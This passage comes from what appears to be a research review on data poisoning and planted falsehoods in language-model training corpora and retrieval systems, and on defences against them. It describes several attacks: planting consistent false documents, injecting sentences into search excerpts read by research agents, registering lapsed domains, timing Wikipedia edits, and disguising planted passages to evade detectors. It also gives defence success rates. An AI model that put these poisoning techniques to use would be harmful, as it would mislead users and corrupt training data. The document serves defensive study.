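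Scientific papers have the same problem. Gracia compared the titles and years of 38,422 retracted papers with those in peS2o, a dataset of research papers, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. In 79% of cases, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction. For 7% of the matched papers, the retraction notice cited falsified or fabricated data. A checker that trusts every published paper can use these papers to confirm false claims.

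This matching is itself a reference check across a whole corpus, and it takes little work because it compares titles instead of claims. Of 150 matches that Gracia examined, 145 were right. Developers could use existing lists to remove or label most of these papers. But the method finds only errors that somebody has reported and an institution has acknowledged, so it would miss a newly planted claim.

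Gracia also tested whether models could tell the current version from the old one. Five models saw both versions of 59 legal passages and had to choose the one that applied. They chose correctly 53% of the time, little better than guessing, and naming the law did not help. When each version carried its date and a label identifying the correction, accuracy rose to 93%, and the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the result shows that a checker benefits from knowing how old its evidence is. In Slocum and colleagues' training experiments, by contrast, a warning in the document had little effect on what the model learned.

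A single AI model made nearly all the judgements in Gracia's study, and several of its quality controls failed at first, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The study also did not show that the datasets caused the models' errors.

### Poisoned references

The easiest sources to search are often also the easiest to alter. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. In each pair, at least one statement must be wrong or out of date. Most of these conflicts are presumably honest mistakes, but a checker could still support or refute the same claim depending on which article it finds. The conflicts also affect 7.3% of the examples in FEVEROUS, a benchmark for fact-checking systems, so some tests that developers use to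 choose a checker contain unreliable answers.

An attacker could also edit the reference before planting the claim elsewhere. Qian reports a small simulated review of 150 passages in which participants thought 78% of the fluent planted passages would probably get through, compared with 12% of the crudest kind. Real editors can look at an account's history, ask for citations and undo a change later, so the true rate could be much lower.

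Fact-checkers that search the open web have another weakness, because they can retrieve planted text as evidence. If someone has planted the methane claim on several sites, a search for evidence about methane and Roman concrete may return those sites first. The checker would then mark the claim as supported, just as an assistant that retrieved those sites would repeat it.

A developer can reduce this risk by using a copy of a reference saved before the attack, or by accepting only sources that outsiders cannot edit. But the saved copy will lack later corrections, and a short list of closed sources will cover fewer claims.

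## Tests of source reputation

A developer who accepts only closed references already judges documents by their origin. Developers could extend this to a whole corpus by giving each source one rating that applies to all its pages. This takes far less work than checking claims one by one, and it gives some information even about claims that appear in no reference. The software that prepares training text or search results could apply the ratings. A model might also discount weak sources without being given ratings, if it has learned in training that some sources are right more often than others.

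### Learning which source is usually right

Models can learn which sources to trust when the training text contains evidence of who was right. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two outlets. The team then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

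When TechNews had been right about all 40, the model repeated its version for 98% of the others. The figure was 100% when TechNews had been right 90% of the time, 92% when it had been right 75% of the time, and 60% when both outlets had been right equally often. Even when one in four of the better outlet's earlier descriptions had been wrong, the model repeated that outlet's version almost every time rather than reproducing its error rate.

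Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from that source's later statements. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a name, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Question-and-answer pairs used only the alias, for example asking what xyz did and answering "queen". Every definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second always named the wrong person.

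In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions, so treating the tags differently could not reduce its training errors. It still learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, as shown by its better answers to later questions about their aliases. The difference was small but held across 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases.

Part of the explanation may lie in the gradients, the directions in which different texts push the model's weights. The team compared the gradient of each definition, g₁, with the gradients of the questions about the same alias, g₂:

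similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

A higher value means that learning the definition helps the model more in answering the question. After the first stage began, the value was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, even though the model had not yet trained on any of them. The team does not regard this as a complete explanation.

Puzzlingly, when the questions asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The overall effect weakened as the team increased the number of examples per weight update, although the model's general performance also fell. The effect grew with model size and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. All of these results come from artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave testing on real training text to future work.

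### Respectable names in false documents

Slocum and colleagues found no similar effect in their synthetic documents. They rewrote the documents about each false claim in three ways. One version attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and the third removed every name and affiliation. The models believed the claims about equally in all three cases.

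Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered the model's belief in the false claim on some tests, especially one where the model chose between a true and a false account written in technical language. But the rewriting often made the documents more generic too, so the loss of apparent expertise may not have caused the drop. Another experiment started from poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Making them more consistent and more direct about the false claim increased belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

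The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the source | The same tag at the start of every definition | Names of people and institutions within the text |
| Evidence of the source's record | Questions and answers about some 2,000 people | Whatever the model had learned in pretraining |
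| Sources compared | Always right and always wrong | Famous, invented and unnamed |
| Text about each new claim | One short definition | Thousands of documents that agree |
| Effect on learning | Small but consistent | None from changing the names |

The results are therefore compatible. An invented institute has no record of mistakes, so there is little to make a model discount it. Slocum and colleagues did not test sources that the model had already learned were unreliable. Thousands of documents that agree could also outweigh a small difference in trust. The test was sensitive enough to register a decline, because the change to everyday language lowered some scores.

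A more informative experiment would give one outlet a long record of errors in the training text, then plant a claim under its name in varying numbers of documents. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer has no good reason to expect a model to reject the methane claim because it comes from an unknown institute.

### Documents marked as false

A warning at the top of a document is the most explicit statement about its reliability that a developer could add. Besides the general warning described earlier, Slocum and colleagues tried a longer one that identified the false parts of the document, and a sentence calling it a fake document from "Makebelievistan". Neither helped with the more plausible claims. Warnings in synthetic conversations didn't help with them either, whether in the user's question or the assistant's reply.

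A simple explanation is that a warning doesn't change what the model has to predict in the rest of the document during training, so the page about Roman concrete still makes "methane" more probable. The warning works only if the model learns to expect "methane" after a warning and "carbon dioxide" everywhere else.

Slocum and colleagues did produce that separation with one kind of label. They trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that listed the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer believed the claims. They suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. A similar instruction at the top of documents worked less well. It prevented belief in egregious claims but only partly reduced belief in others.

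Even a plain denial may not carry over to related questions. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on definitions stating either that an alias was a certain person or that it was not. The positive statements had more influence than the negative ones on direct questions about who the alias was. They had no more influence than the negative ones on questions about the person's life, such as which country the person had lived in.

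*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately keeping some false text in the training data, with an explicit label and a correction beside each claim. Adding corrections is sensible, because the model in the experiments above was warned that "methane" was wrong but was not also trained on many accurate documents. However, the results for the longer warning suggest that a correction at the top of a false document would not be enough if the model still learns to predict the document.

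*Beyond Belief* (2026) avoids that problem by training the model only on its reply. In each example, the user shows the model a message and makes a request based on it. The model can submit a form, send a payment, share the message, schedule an event or do nothing. For 249 messages containing generated misinformation, the correct reply is always to do nothing and decline the request with the same sentence. Because the false message is in the user's turn, the training never directly teaches the model to write it.

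This design is better suited to an assistant that reads suspicious messages than to a model that learns from a web crawl, where the documents themselves are the training targets. It also uses one reply for all the false messages, so a model may have learned to recognise the style of generated misinformation rather than to judge the claims. The design needed a control because training on genuine requests alone made the model more willing to act.

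All these labels require someone to know which text is false, and a developer who knows that can usually delete it. A label for the source would be more useful, because a developer can add it without checking any particular claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who found that adding a fixed string to the start of useful documents improved a model's answers to questions about them. Whether a document counted as useful depended on how often other documents covered its subject, not on its accuracy, so the result is only indirect evidence that labels would protect against planted claims.

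### Which source wins in a conflict

A model that retrieves documents can compare their sources while answering. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Each pair gave different values for one fact about an invented person, place or organisation, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. The team first measured the probability of each answer without any sources, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured it again:

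source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)

If attributing answer A to a government agency and answer B to a social media user raises the probability of A from 50% to 62%, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Averaging this difference over many pairs and both orders of presentation separates the effect of the source from any preference for a particular answer.

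Government agencies ranked first overall, followed by newspapers, and then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also preferred a table with a source to one without, and favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So the models discount weak sources to some extent when the source is stated next to the claim.

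Repetition reversed this preference. When the same social media user supplied two identical tables and a government agency supplied one that contradicted them, all 13 models favoured the social media user. The average shift from the test without repetition was 30 percentage points. When two different users supplied one table each, the shift was only slightly larger, at 34 points. But when the two users' tables were merged into one with both names listed above it, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government agency. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who supported the claim.

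Instructing models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Asking a model which source is more credible is also an unreliable test. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was significantly opposed to the preference shown in their answers to questions.

Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same source did not help an attacker against search agents, which seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues' result with repeated tables. The tasks may explain the difference, because Schuster and colleagues made the models choose an answer immediately, without reasoning, while the search agents read whole pages and wrote recommendations. Many of the agents also used newer models. The result with repeated tables is a warning for simple retrieval systems, but not an estimate for current research agents.

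An anonymous comment can still strongly influence a research agent's report. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech added a sentence of about 13 words to the search excerpt for one frequently retrieved page, usually on Reddit, without changing the live page. The sentence recommended something that did not exist, such as a restaurant. When the excerpt reached an agent, the final report mentioned the invented name in 38% to 51% of cases, depending on the agent.

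With full Reddit threads, the planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on an altered page mentioned the name. Two of the three agents recommended an invented roadside assistance company in 67% and 100% of cases, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30% and 0%. The team suspects that the language model is more sceptical about unknown cryptocurrencies. Both recommendations came from the same kind of source, so if the team is right, the caution depended on the topic.

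After an early version of this work appeared, moderators of a Reddit group on medical supplements reported similar attacks. The team then ran 460 questions about supplements through one agent. The planted excerpt reached the agent in 99 cases, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) mentioned a nonexistent compound. All three agents in the main experiments used GPT-4o mini, which is old and small by current standards, so newer models may do better.

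### Building reputation into the system

Finetuning can make a model's use of sources more consistent. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained a copy to give the same answers with repeated tables as the original gave without them. The quantity to minimise was

loss = 0.2 × D(original, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, copy with repetition)

where D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those of the original model, which always sees the tables without repetition. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second removes the effect of repetition.

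This training, together with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source from 45.9 to 9.6 points, or by 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a social media user repeated the claim, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The training used only newspapers and named individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. It may not carry over to ordinary prose, where repetition is harder to recognise than in identical tables.

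This method does not change the model's existing ranking of sources. The retrieval system by Hwang and colleagues learns each source's reliability from its agreement with other sources, so it can correct a wrong ranking, but only for sources with enough answers to compare.

A blunter option is to block a whole class of sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight platforms with user-written content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran one agent on 176 questions. The block stops planted comments on those platforms from reaching the agent.

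| Average per report | All sources | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from word embeddings | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The team concludes that blocking these platforms degrades the reports, but the measured loss in quality is tiny. They argue, reasonably, that the score mostly reflects how well the language model writes and would barely change if first-hand experience were lost. The test therefore doesn't show how much users would lose. Only three of the 748 citations in reports from OpenAI's research product were to these platforms, so a commercial product can do largely without citing them. A fixed list would still miss small forums and pages on personal websites, such as Germain's.

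For training data, Graf and colleagues propose three less drastic filters. They have not tested any of them.

The first would separate comments from the main text of a page, then remove them or apply stricter rules to them. A false comment could then no longer pass the quality filter just because it appears with a good article. The separation would help little on a forum, where the users' posts are the main text.

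The second filter would flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. About 21% of pages with WordPress comments allowed this, compared with 6% of pages with Facebook's comment system. WordPress appeared on 85% of all pages with comments, so stricter default settings there could also block many such posts before a crawler collects the pages.

The third would compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. This could expose a sudden campaign across many sites. However, it would also flag any honest new comment on an old article, and it would not work on pages that appear in only one crawl.

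### Borrowed reputation

An attacker can exploit another source's good reputation instead of building one. Graf and colleagues describe earlier work by Carlini and colleagues (2024) that demonstrated two ways to do this. The first uses public datasets that list web addresses without including the pages, so each developer has to download the text. If a site's domain has lapsed, an attacker can register it and publish different text at an address that the dataset's creators had chosen for good reasons. The second uses Wikipedia, which developers often train on through copies made on a schedule. A false edit can enter the corpus if the copy is made before volunteers undo it.

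Some false edits last much longer. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov describe the "Zhemao hoaxes", in which one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. Comparing copies from different months would not have exposed these articles, because they stayed in place for years.

A source that is nearly always right is especially useful to an attacker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the reliable tag on false definitions for 5% of the people and the unreliable tag on true definitions for another 5%. The model learned more from the reliable tag's false definitions than from the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. A model could similarly learn a false claim about methane planted on an otherwise accurate site about Roman engineering.

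The source's name can also be false. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, every attribution was text in the prompt, as were the circulation figures and follower counts that raised the models' trust. A planted page can easily include an invented newspaper or a large readership. A system that rates sources should therefore identify the source by the web address or a verified account and ignore any description of the source on the page.

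Several defences make it harder to borrow a site's reputation. A dataset's publisher can store a digital fingerprint of each page, so that later users notice if the text at an address has changed. A developer can use versions of Wikipedia articles that have survived for some weeks, though their information will be slightly older. Rating an article separately from the comments below it would also limit what a commenter gains from the host site. These defences block the easiest attacks but don't help against a patient contributor with a good record.

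Reputation can also narrow the search for planted claims without deciding which documents are false. By Graf and colleagues' counts, pages that accept anonymous comments make up roughly 0.8% of a crawl (3.4% × 23%), or 8 million documents in a billion. Suppose that 200 of the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier example are among these pages. A detector with 92% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 184 of the 200, along with about 80,000 harmless pages. Its precision would be about 0.23%, which is about 100 times its precision on the whole corpus but still far too low for manual review.

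Screening only user-written pages is more practical in retrieval. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov estimate that doing this with a language model would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, compared with 33% to 61% for screening every page. An attacker who knows that only user-written pages are screened can publish elsewhere.

These methods particularly disadvantage good sources that few people know. Ratings based on popularity would miss many of them, as PageRank did in Google's test of *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Blocking Reddit removes a planted recommendation for a supplement, but also a patient's honest account of a side effect that no journal has yet described. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that special interests can capture them and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. Training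 a model to hold firmly to its preference for government sources would make it harder to mislead with repeated posts, but also harder to correct when the government is wrong.

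## Tests of comparing documents with one another

A cross-document check looks for conflicts between documents. It doesn't need a trusted reference or a rating of each source, so it can cover subjects that no encyclopaedia mentions, as long as several people have written about them. Its main weakness is that someone who plants a claim can also plant other pages that agree with it.

### Comparing pages in pairs

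The check starts with a search for passages about the same claim. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges how two statements relate, then labels each pair of passages as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated. Its verdict can change with the order of the two statements, so *RADAR* (2026), a defence for retrieval systems, runs it in both orders and takes the geometric mean:

conflict between A and B = √(conflict of A with B × conflict of B with A)

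If the model returns 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the combined score is 0.6. A score near zero in either order brings the combined score close to zero, so a single mistaken reading is less likely to create a false conflict.

A simple way to find outliers is to count how many of the other relevant pages each page contradicts. Suppose a search about Roman concrete returns three accurate pages, the planted page about methane and a guide to aqueducts. Of the ten pairs these pages form, three agree, three conflict and four are unrelated. The table compares this case with one where ten planted pages name methane, each in different words.

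| | One planted page | Ten planted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages that each planted page contradicts | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Relevant pages that each accurate page contradicts | 1 of 3 (33%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |

Comparing documents with one another reveals the falsehood when one page is planted. When ten are planted, the accurate pages become the outliers, and a system that deletes outliers would delete them.

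The labels can also be wrong, even when the model is confident. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), which builds a network of contradictions between retrieved documents, found that its NLI model usually gave a probability of contradiction very close to 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference. But *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that another common NLI model gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to texts that were merely unrelated. Such a model might label the methane page and the guide to aqueducts as contradictory. *RADAR* compares short answers instead of whole passages, which should make this mistake less likely.

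### A detector with five signals

Giri and colleagues combined a cross-document check with four other signals. Their detector examines each retrieved document for:

- phrases typical of hidden instructions or added contradictions
- odd formatting, such as too many capitals or repeated text
- conflict between the first and second halves of the document
- conflict with the other retrieved documents
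- an embedding far from the average of the retrieved documents

The resulting probability of poisoning forms part of a wider score:

trust = 0.40 × factuality + 0.35 × consistency + 0.25 × (1 − probability of poisoning)

Factuality here measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer, so it is a groundedness check despite its name. Consistency measures how well these documents agree with one another. The system reduces the score further if the probability of poisoning exceeds 0.7, and it flags a case if the final score is below 0.5.

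The main test used short documents made from TruthfulQA, each containing a question and its best answer. The team had Llama 3.3 70B answer 50 questions using a clean collection and the same 50 using a collection where 30% of the documents had been altered. That gave 15 poisoned cases among 100.

| Alteration | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% | 93.8% |
| Added contradicting statement | 53.3% | 88.9% |
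| Misleading qualifiers | 20.0% | 100% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% | No flags |
| Mixture of all four | 40.0% | 100% |

The system missed all 15 cases of swapped names and numbers, which come closest to a semantically clean falsehood. Its 91% accuracy on the mixture is only six points above the 85% that a system would score if it never flagged anything.

To see what each part contributed, the team recalculated the scores on the mixture with some parts left out. Factuality alone found none of the 15 poisoned cases. Factuality and consistency together found two, with three false alarms. The five-signal detector alone found eight, with two false alarms. The team did not remove the detector's signals one by one, so the results do not show how many of those eight detections depended on comparing documents. The clearest measure of what comparing documents contributed is therefore the small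 gain, from zero to two, from adding consistency.

But the test gave that part little to compare. Each document answered a different question, so a document with a swapped name usually had no accurate counterpart to contradict it. In a second test, on 40 related rules for writing secure software, the system caught 58.3% of the swaps but missed every added contradiction and misleading qualifier. The team attributes the improvement on swaps to conflicts between documents. Only 29.2% of the system's flags were correct, which works out to 7 poisoned cases caught and 17 of 68 clean ones wrongly flagged. On documents from the FEVER benchmark, its overall accuracy was 73%, below the 85% it would have scored by flagging nothing.

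### Separate answers

RobustRAG compares documents indirectly, by answering from each passage separately and then combining the answers. Xiang and colleagues proved a guarantee for it and also tested it against real attacks, with one malicious passage among ten. Without a defence, hidden instructions succeeded more than 90% of the time in some cases. With RobustRAG, neither hidden instructions nor planted falsehoods succeeded more than 15% of the time. Accuracy on clean passages usually changed little. The largest loss on short questions was 7 percentage points, with one version of the method, and it disappeared when the system answered from groups of three passages.

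The protection weakens quickly as planted passages become more common. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on three question collections, giving each defence the same ten passages per question. The table shows how often the planted answer appeared in responses from Llama 2 13B, an old model.

| Defence | Three planted passages | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
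| None | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| RobustRAG | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | 12–18% | 30–48% |

Three planted passages out of ten misled RobustRAG in up to a third of cases, even though they were a minority. One reason is that many genuine passages don't contain the answer. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of retrieved passages do not directly contain it. By that estimate, only about two of the seven genuine passages would contain the right answer, compared with three planted passages that contain the wrong one.

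With GPT-4o, RobustRAG hardly helped. Three planted passages succeeded in 24% to 30% of cases with RobustRAG and 22% to 32% without it. The stronger model apparently resisted many of the planted passages even when it read them all together.

### Suspicious clusters

Zhou and colleagues designed TrustRAG to work even when most of the retrieved passages are planted. In its first stage, it sorts the passages into two groups by their embeddings and checks whether either group's members are unusually similar. It also measures how many words the passages share, so that it does not discard genuine passages when only one planted passage is among them. In the second stage, the language model writes out relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and answers from whichever is more reliable.

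The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the Natural Questions collection. The column headings show the percentage of passages that were planted.

| Defence | Accuracy, 0% | Attack success, 20% | Attack success, 60% | Attack success, 100% | Accuracy, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 73% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| RobustRAG | 61% | 27% | 63% | 83% | 11% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 65% | 50% | 3% | 6% | 67% |
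| TrustRAG, both stages | 82% | 9% | 1% | 2% | 83% |

The first stage alone did little against a single planted passage, because there were no similar passages to expose it. The second stage corrected most of these cases. TrustRAG took about twice as long as an undefended system, compared with about twelve times as long for RobustRAG.

The passages in the last column are all false, so the system could not have found the correct answers in them. TrustRAG probably threw out most of the planted text and let the model answer from memory, since the same model answered 70% of the questions correctly without any passages, close to the 67% for the first stage alone. That is a sensible fallback for well-known facts, but people use retrieval largely for questions that a model can't answer from memory, and these results are weak evidence of how TrustRAG would handle those.

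### The cost of removing too much

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that no model could have learned about in training, and on HotpotQA, an older public collection. Nothing was planted in either one for this comparison.

| Questions | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with ordinary retrieval | Accuracy with TrustRAG | Passages removed |
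|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 3.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 91.5% |
| HotpotQA | 37.2% | 49.1% | 43.7% | 12.8% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nine-tenths of the honest passages and nearly all the benefit of retrieval. Accuracy stayed between 4.3% and 12.6% at every setting of its similarity threshold. Articles about the same invented event probably resemble one another, and the model has no knowledge of its own that could confirm them. On HotpotQA the loss was modest, partly because the model could already answer many of the questions without retrieval.

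Jung and colleagues also propose an attack that mixes false text with harmless text so that the planted passages look less alike. TrustRAG reduced the attack's success more than the other six defences did on average, but the attack still succeeded on 23.3% of NeoQA questions and 29.1% of HotpotQA questions. Accuracy on NeoQA under attack was only 9.1%. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that a system has found the false passages or that it has discarded most of the evidence.

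Newer models still needed a defence. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded against RobustRAG 61.3% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 56.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Against TrustRAG, the rates were 23.9% and 8.3%. But the attack's passages contain many out-of-place words, so a reader or a fluency filter might catch text that these defences missed.

### Agreement as a warning sign

Planted documents are also more effective in training when they agree with one another. Slocum and colleagues started with poor synthetic documents, which contradicted the false story in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and improved one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story strengthened the models' belief in it much more than making them realistic did.

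The team measured how consistent documents were with one shared description, but documents that follow the same description will also agree with one another. Letting planted pages disagree, to make them look less coordinated, would probably weaken their effect. A competent campaign will therefore plant pages that agree, and unusually close agreement might reveal the campaign.

Jiao and colleagues built GuardRAG on this idea. It retrieves twice the usual number of passages, removes near-copies and groups the rest by their embeddings. It then scores every group of at least three passages:

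suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) ÷ spread

Spread is the average distance of the passages from the centre of their group. Suppose five planted pages about methane have a relevance of 0.9 and a spread of 0.2, while three accurate pages have the same relevance and a spread of 0.4. The planted group scores about 8.1 and the accurate group about 3.1, so the system removes the planted group.

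In tests with three kinds of attack, the planted passages all fell into a single group in 862 of 900 cases. When five of the ten passages were planted, the planted answer appeared in 2% to 8% of Llama 2 13B's responses with GuardRAG, far less often than with the other defences. The rate rose to 23% when the attacker could test passages against GuardRAG and choose the ones that escaped it, compared with 77% without a defence.

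Honest passages can agree just as closely. When the team added reworded versions of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. News sites that rewrite the same agency report could produce this pattern every day. Jiao and colleagues leave the problem of separating malicious coordination from legitimate agreement to future work.

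GuardRAG and the simple outlier count fail in opposite situations. If there is one planted page about methane, the outlier count finds it, but GuardRAG may remove the three accurate pages because they form the only tight group. If there are ten planted pages, GuardRAG may remove them, while the outlier count removes the accurate ones. An operator who doesn't know how many pages are planted can't safely choose between the two rules.

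TrustRAG's first stage and GuardRAG also look for similar text, but a campaign can repeat a claim in texts that have little else in common. A detector for training data would probably have to extract the claims and look for one that suddenly gains support from hundreds of documents. This search would flag the methane claim, but it would also flag a real discovery in the week after its announcement.

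### Searching a whole encyclopaedia

The defences above compare a few passages retrieved for a user's question. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* describes CLAIRE, a system that looks for contradictions anywhere in English Wikipedia. CLAIRE takes one statement, searches for passages that might contradict it and uses the results to plan the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also look up unfamiliar terms and check whether two passages refer to the same person. Finally, it gives the statement a score from 0 to 1 for a human reviewer.

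CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts as contradicting another fact there, and reviewers confirmed 23 of the conflicts, a precision of 52%. Those 23 suggest that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another. The estimate is a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts.

A precision of 52% is high for a search of this size, but it covers contradictions of every kind, not just those caused by planted claims. The team's estimate implies between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts in the whole encyclopaedia, most of them presumably honest errors. If someone planted 250 false claims among 80 million honest conflicts, even a perfect contradiction detector would find 320,000 honest conflicts for every planted claim. It would also show only that two statements disagree, so a reviewer would still have to work out which was false.

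On the test portion of a harder benchmark of 955 facts, CLAIRE scored a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark probably understates how well CLAIRE does on ordinary text, because the team selected facts that looked inconsistent to a simpler system.

All the experiments together cost no more than $4,000, but that total covers several systems and datasets, so it doesn't give a price per fact. The team's figures imply that Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts. Even at one cent each, checking them all would cost $24 million. If CLAIRE flagged the same share as in the sample, reviewers would have about 150 million flags to check. The team's hired annotators spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. At that rate, the reviews would take 16 million hours.

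A filter that takes little compute can reduce the work. To build the benchmark, the team first ran a simple search and a small model over 89,300 facts, which left 1,880 candidates. In a study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

None of these experiments searched a web-scale pretraining corpus. Wikipedia is a small part of many such corpora, and the CLAIRE team left technical, medical and legal text to future work. Checking every pair of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents would take about 47 billion billion comparisons, so any practical method would have to search for likely conflicts first, as CLAIRE does. The web would also be a harder test than an encyclopaedia because it contains far more copies, jokes and pages that quote a false claim to correct it.

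Some contradictions appear only when three or more passages are compared. One Wikipedia article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article placed the sentence in a particular king's tomb and dated it to the 28th or 27th century. A third dated the inscription from that tomb to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. The second and third articles contradict the first only when combined, so a checker that compares two passages at a time could miss the conflict.

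### Honest disagreement and changed facts

Many apparent conflicts are not errors. CLAIRE and the systems tested alongside it often confused people or things that shared a name. They also flagged harmless rounding, translated titles and differences between what two people believed. The annotators also needed rules for cases such as a population given as 4.8 million in one place and 5 million in another.

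Chemical names and formulas can also cause false alarms. Two Wikipedia articles listed the elements in the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl in different orders, and both versions were valid. Pages about Roman concrete could cause the same problem, because one may refer to calcite and another to calcium carbonate. A checker without the relevant knowledge might report this as a conflict, even though both pages are accurate, and miss the more important difference between carbon dioxide and methane.

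Scholarly disagreement, such as the dispute over hot mixing in Roman concrete, is harder to handle because the conflict is real. CLAIRE's error analysis lists legitimate differences of interpretation as a cause of false flags. Deleting the minority view would make a corpus more consistent, but it could remove a correct argument that most experts have not yet accepted. In such cases, a model would learn more from text that attributes each position to the people who hold it.

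When a fact changes, the newest accurate page can look false. Indonesia joined the BRICS group in January 2025, and the first reports conflicted with every older page that described the country as a non-member, as a planted report would have. An outlier count would have flagged these accurate reports, and a system like TrustRAG might have rejected them because the model had learned the older fact.

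Comparing the dates of the pages would resolve many of these conflicts. CLAIRE sometimes flagged two statements that were true at different times, because the extracted facts no longer included a date. But an attacker can put a recent date on a false page, so Xiang and colleagues treat timestamps as unreliable. A date recorded by the crawler would be harder to fake, although it shows only when the crawler found the page, not whether the news on it is true.

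## Tests that look for the falsehood inside the model

A developer can examine the model that trained on the documents or is answering from them, instead of checking the documents themselves. A planted claim can leave traces in the numbers the model computes as well as in its answers. Most tests for these traces need a suspected claim, a known true answer or a clean model for comparison, so they are better at confirming a suspicion than at finding a claim nobody suspects.

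### Truth probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *truth probe* is a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. A simple one calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations at the end of the statement, and w and b are numbers fitted to statements already labelled true or false. If w · h + b is 2, the probability is 88%, and if it is −2, the probability is 12%.

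A truth probe is trained to recognize the activations that usually accompany statements the model has learned as true. It doesn't check those statements against the facts. If a model has fully absorbed the methane claim, an accurate probe will classify the claim as true, and only someone who knows that the gas is carbon dioxide will notice a problem.

Slocum and colleagues found this pattern in their finetuned Llama model. They trained ordinary probes on 200 general knowledge questions and tested them on pairs of statements about each planted claim. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes mostly classified the false statement as true and the accurate one as false. The probes did much the same when the claim appeared only in the system prompt, although models give up such claims far more easily when challenged. An ordinary probe therefore can't distinguish a firm belief from one that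 comes only from the prompt.

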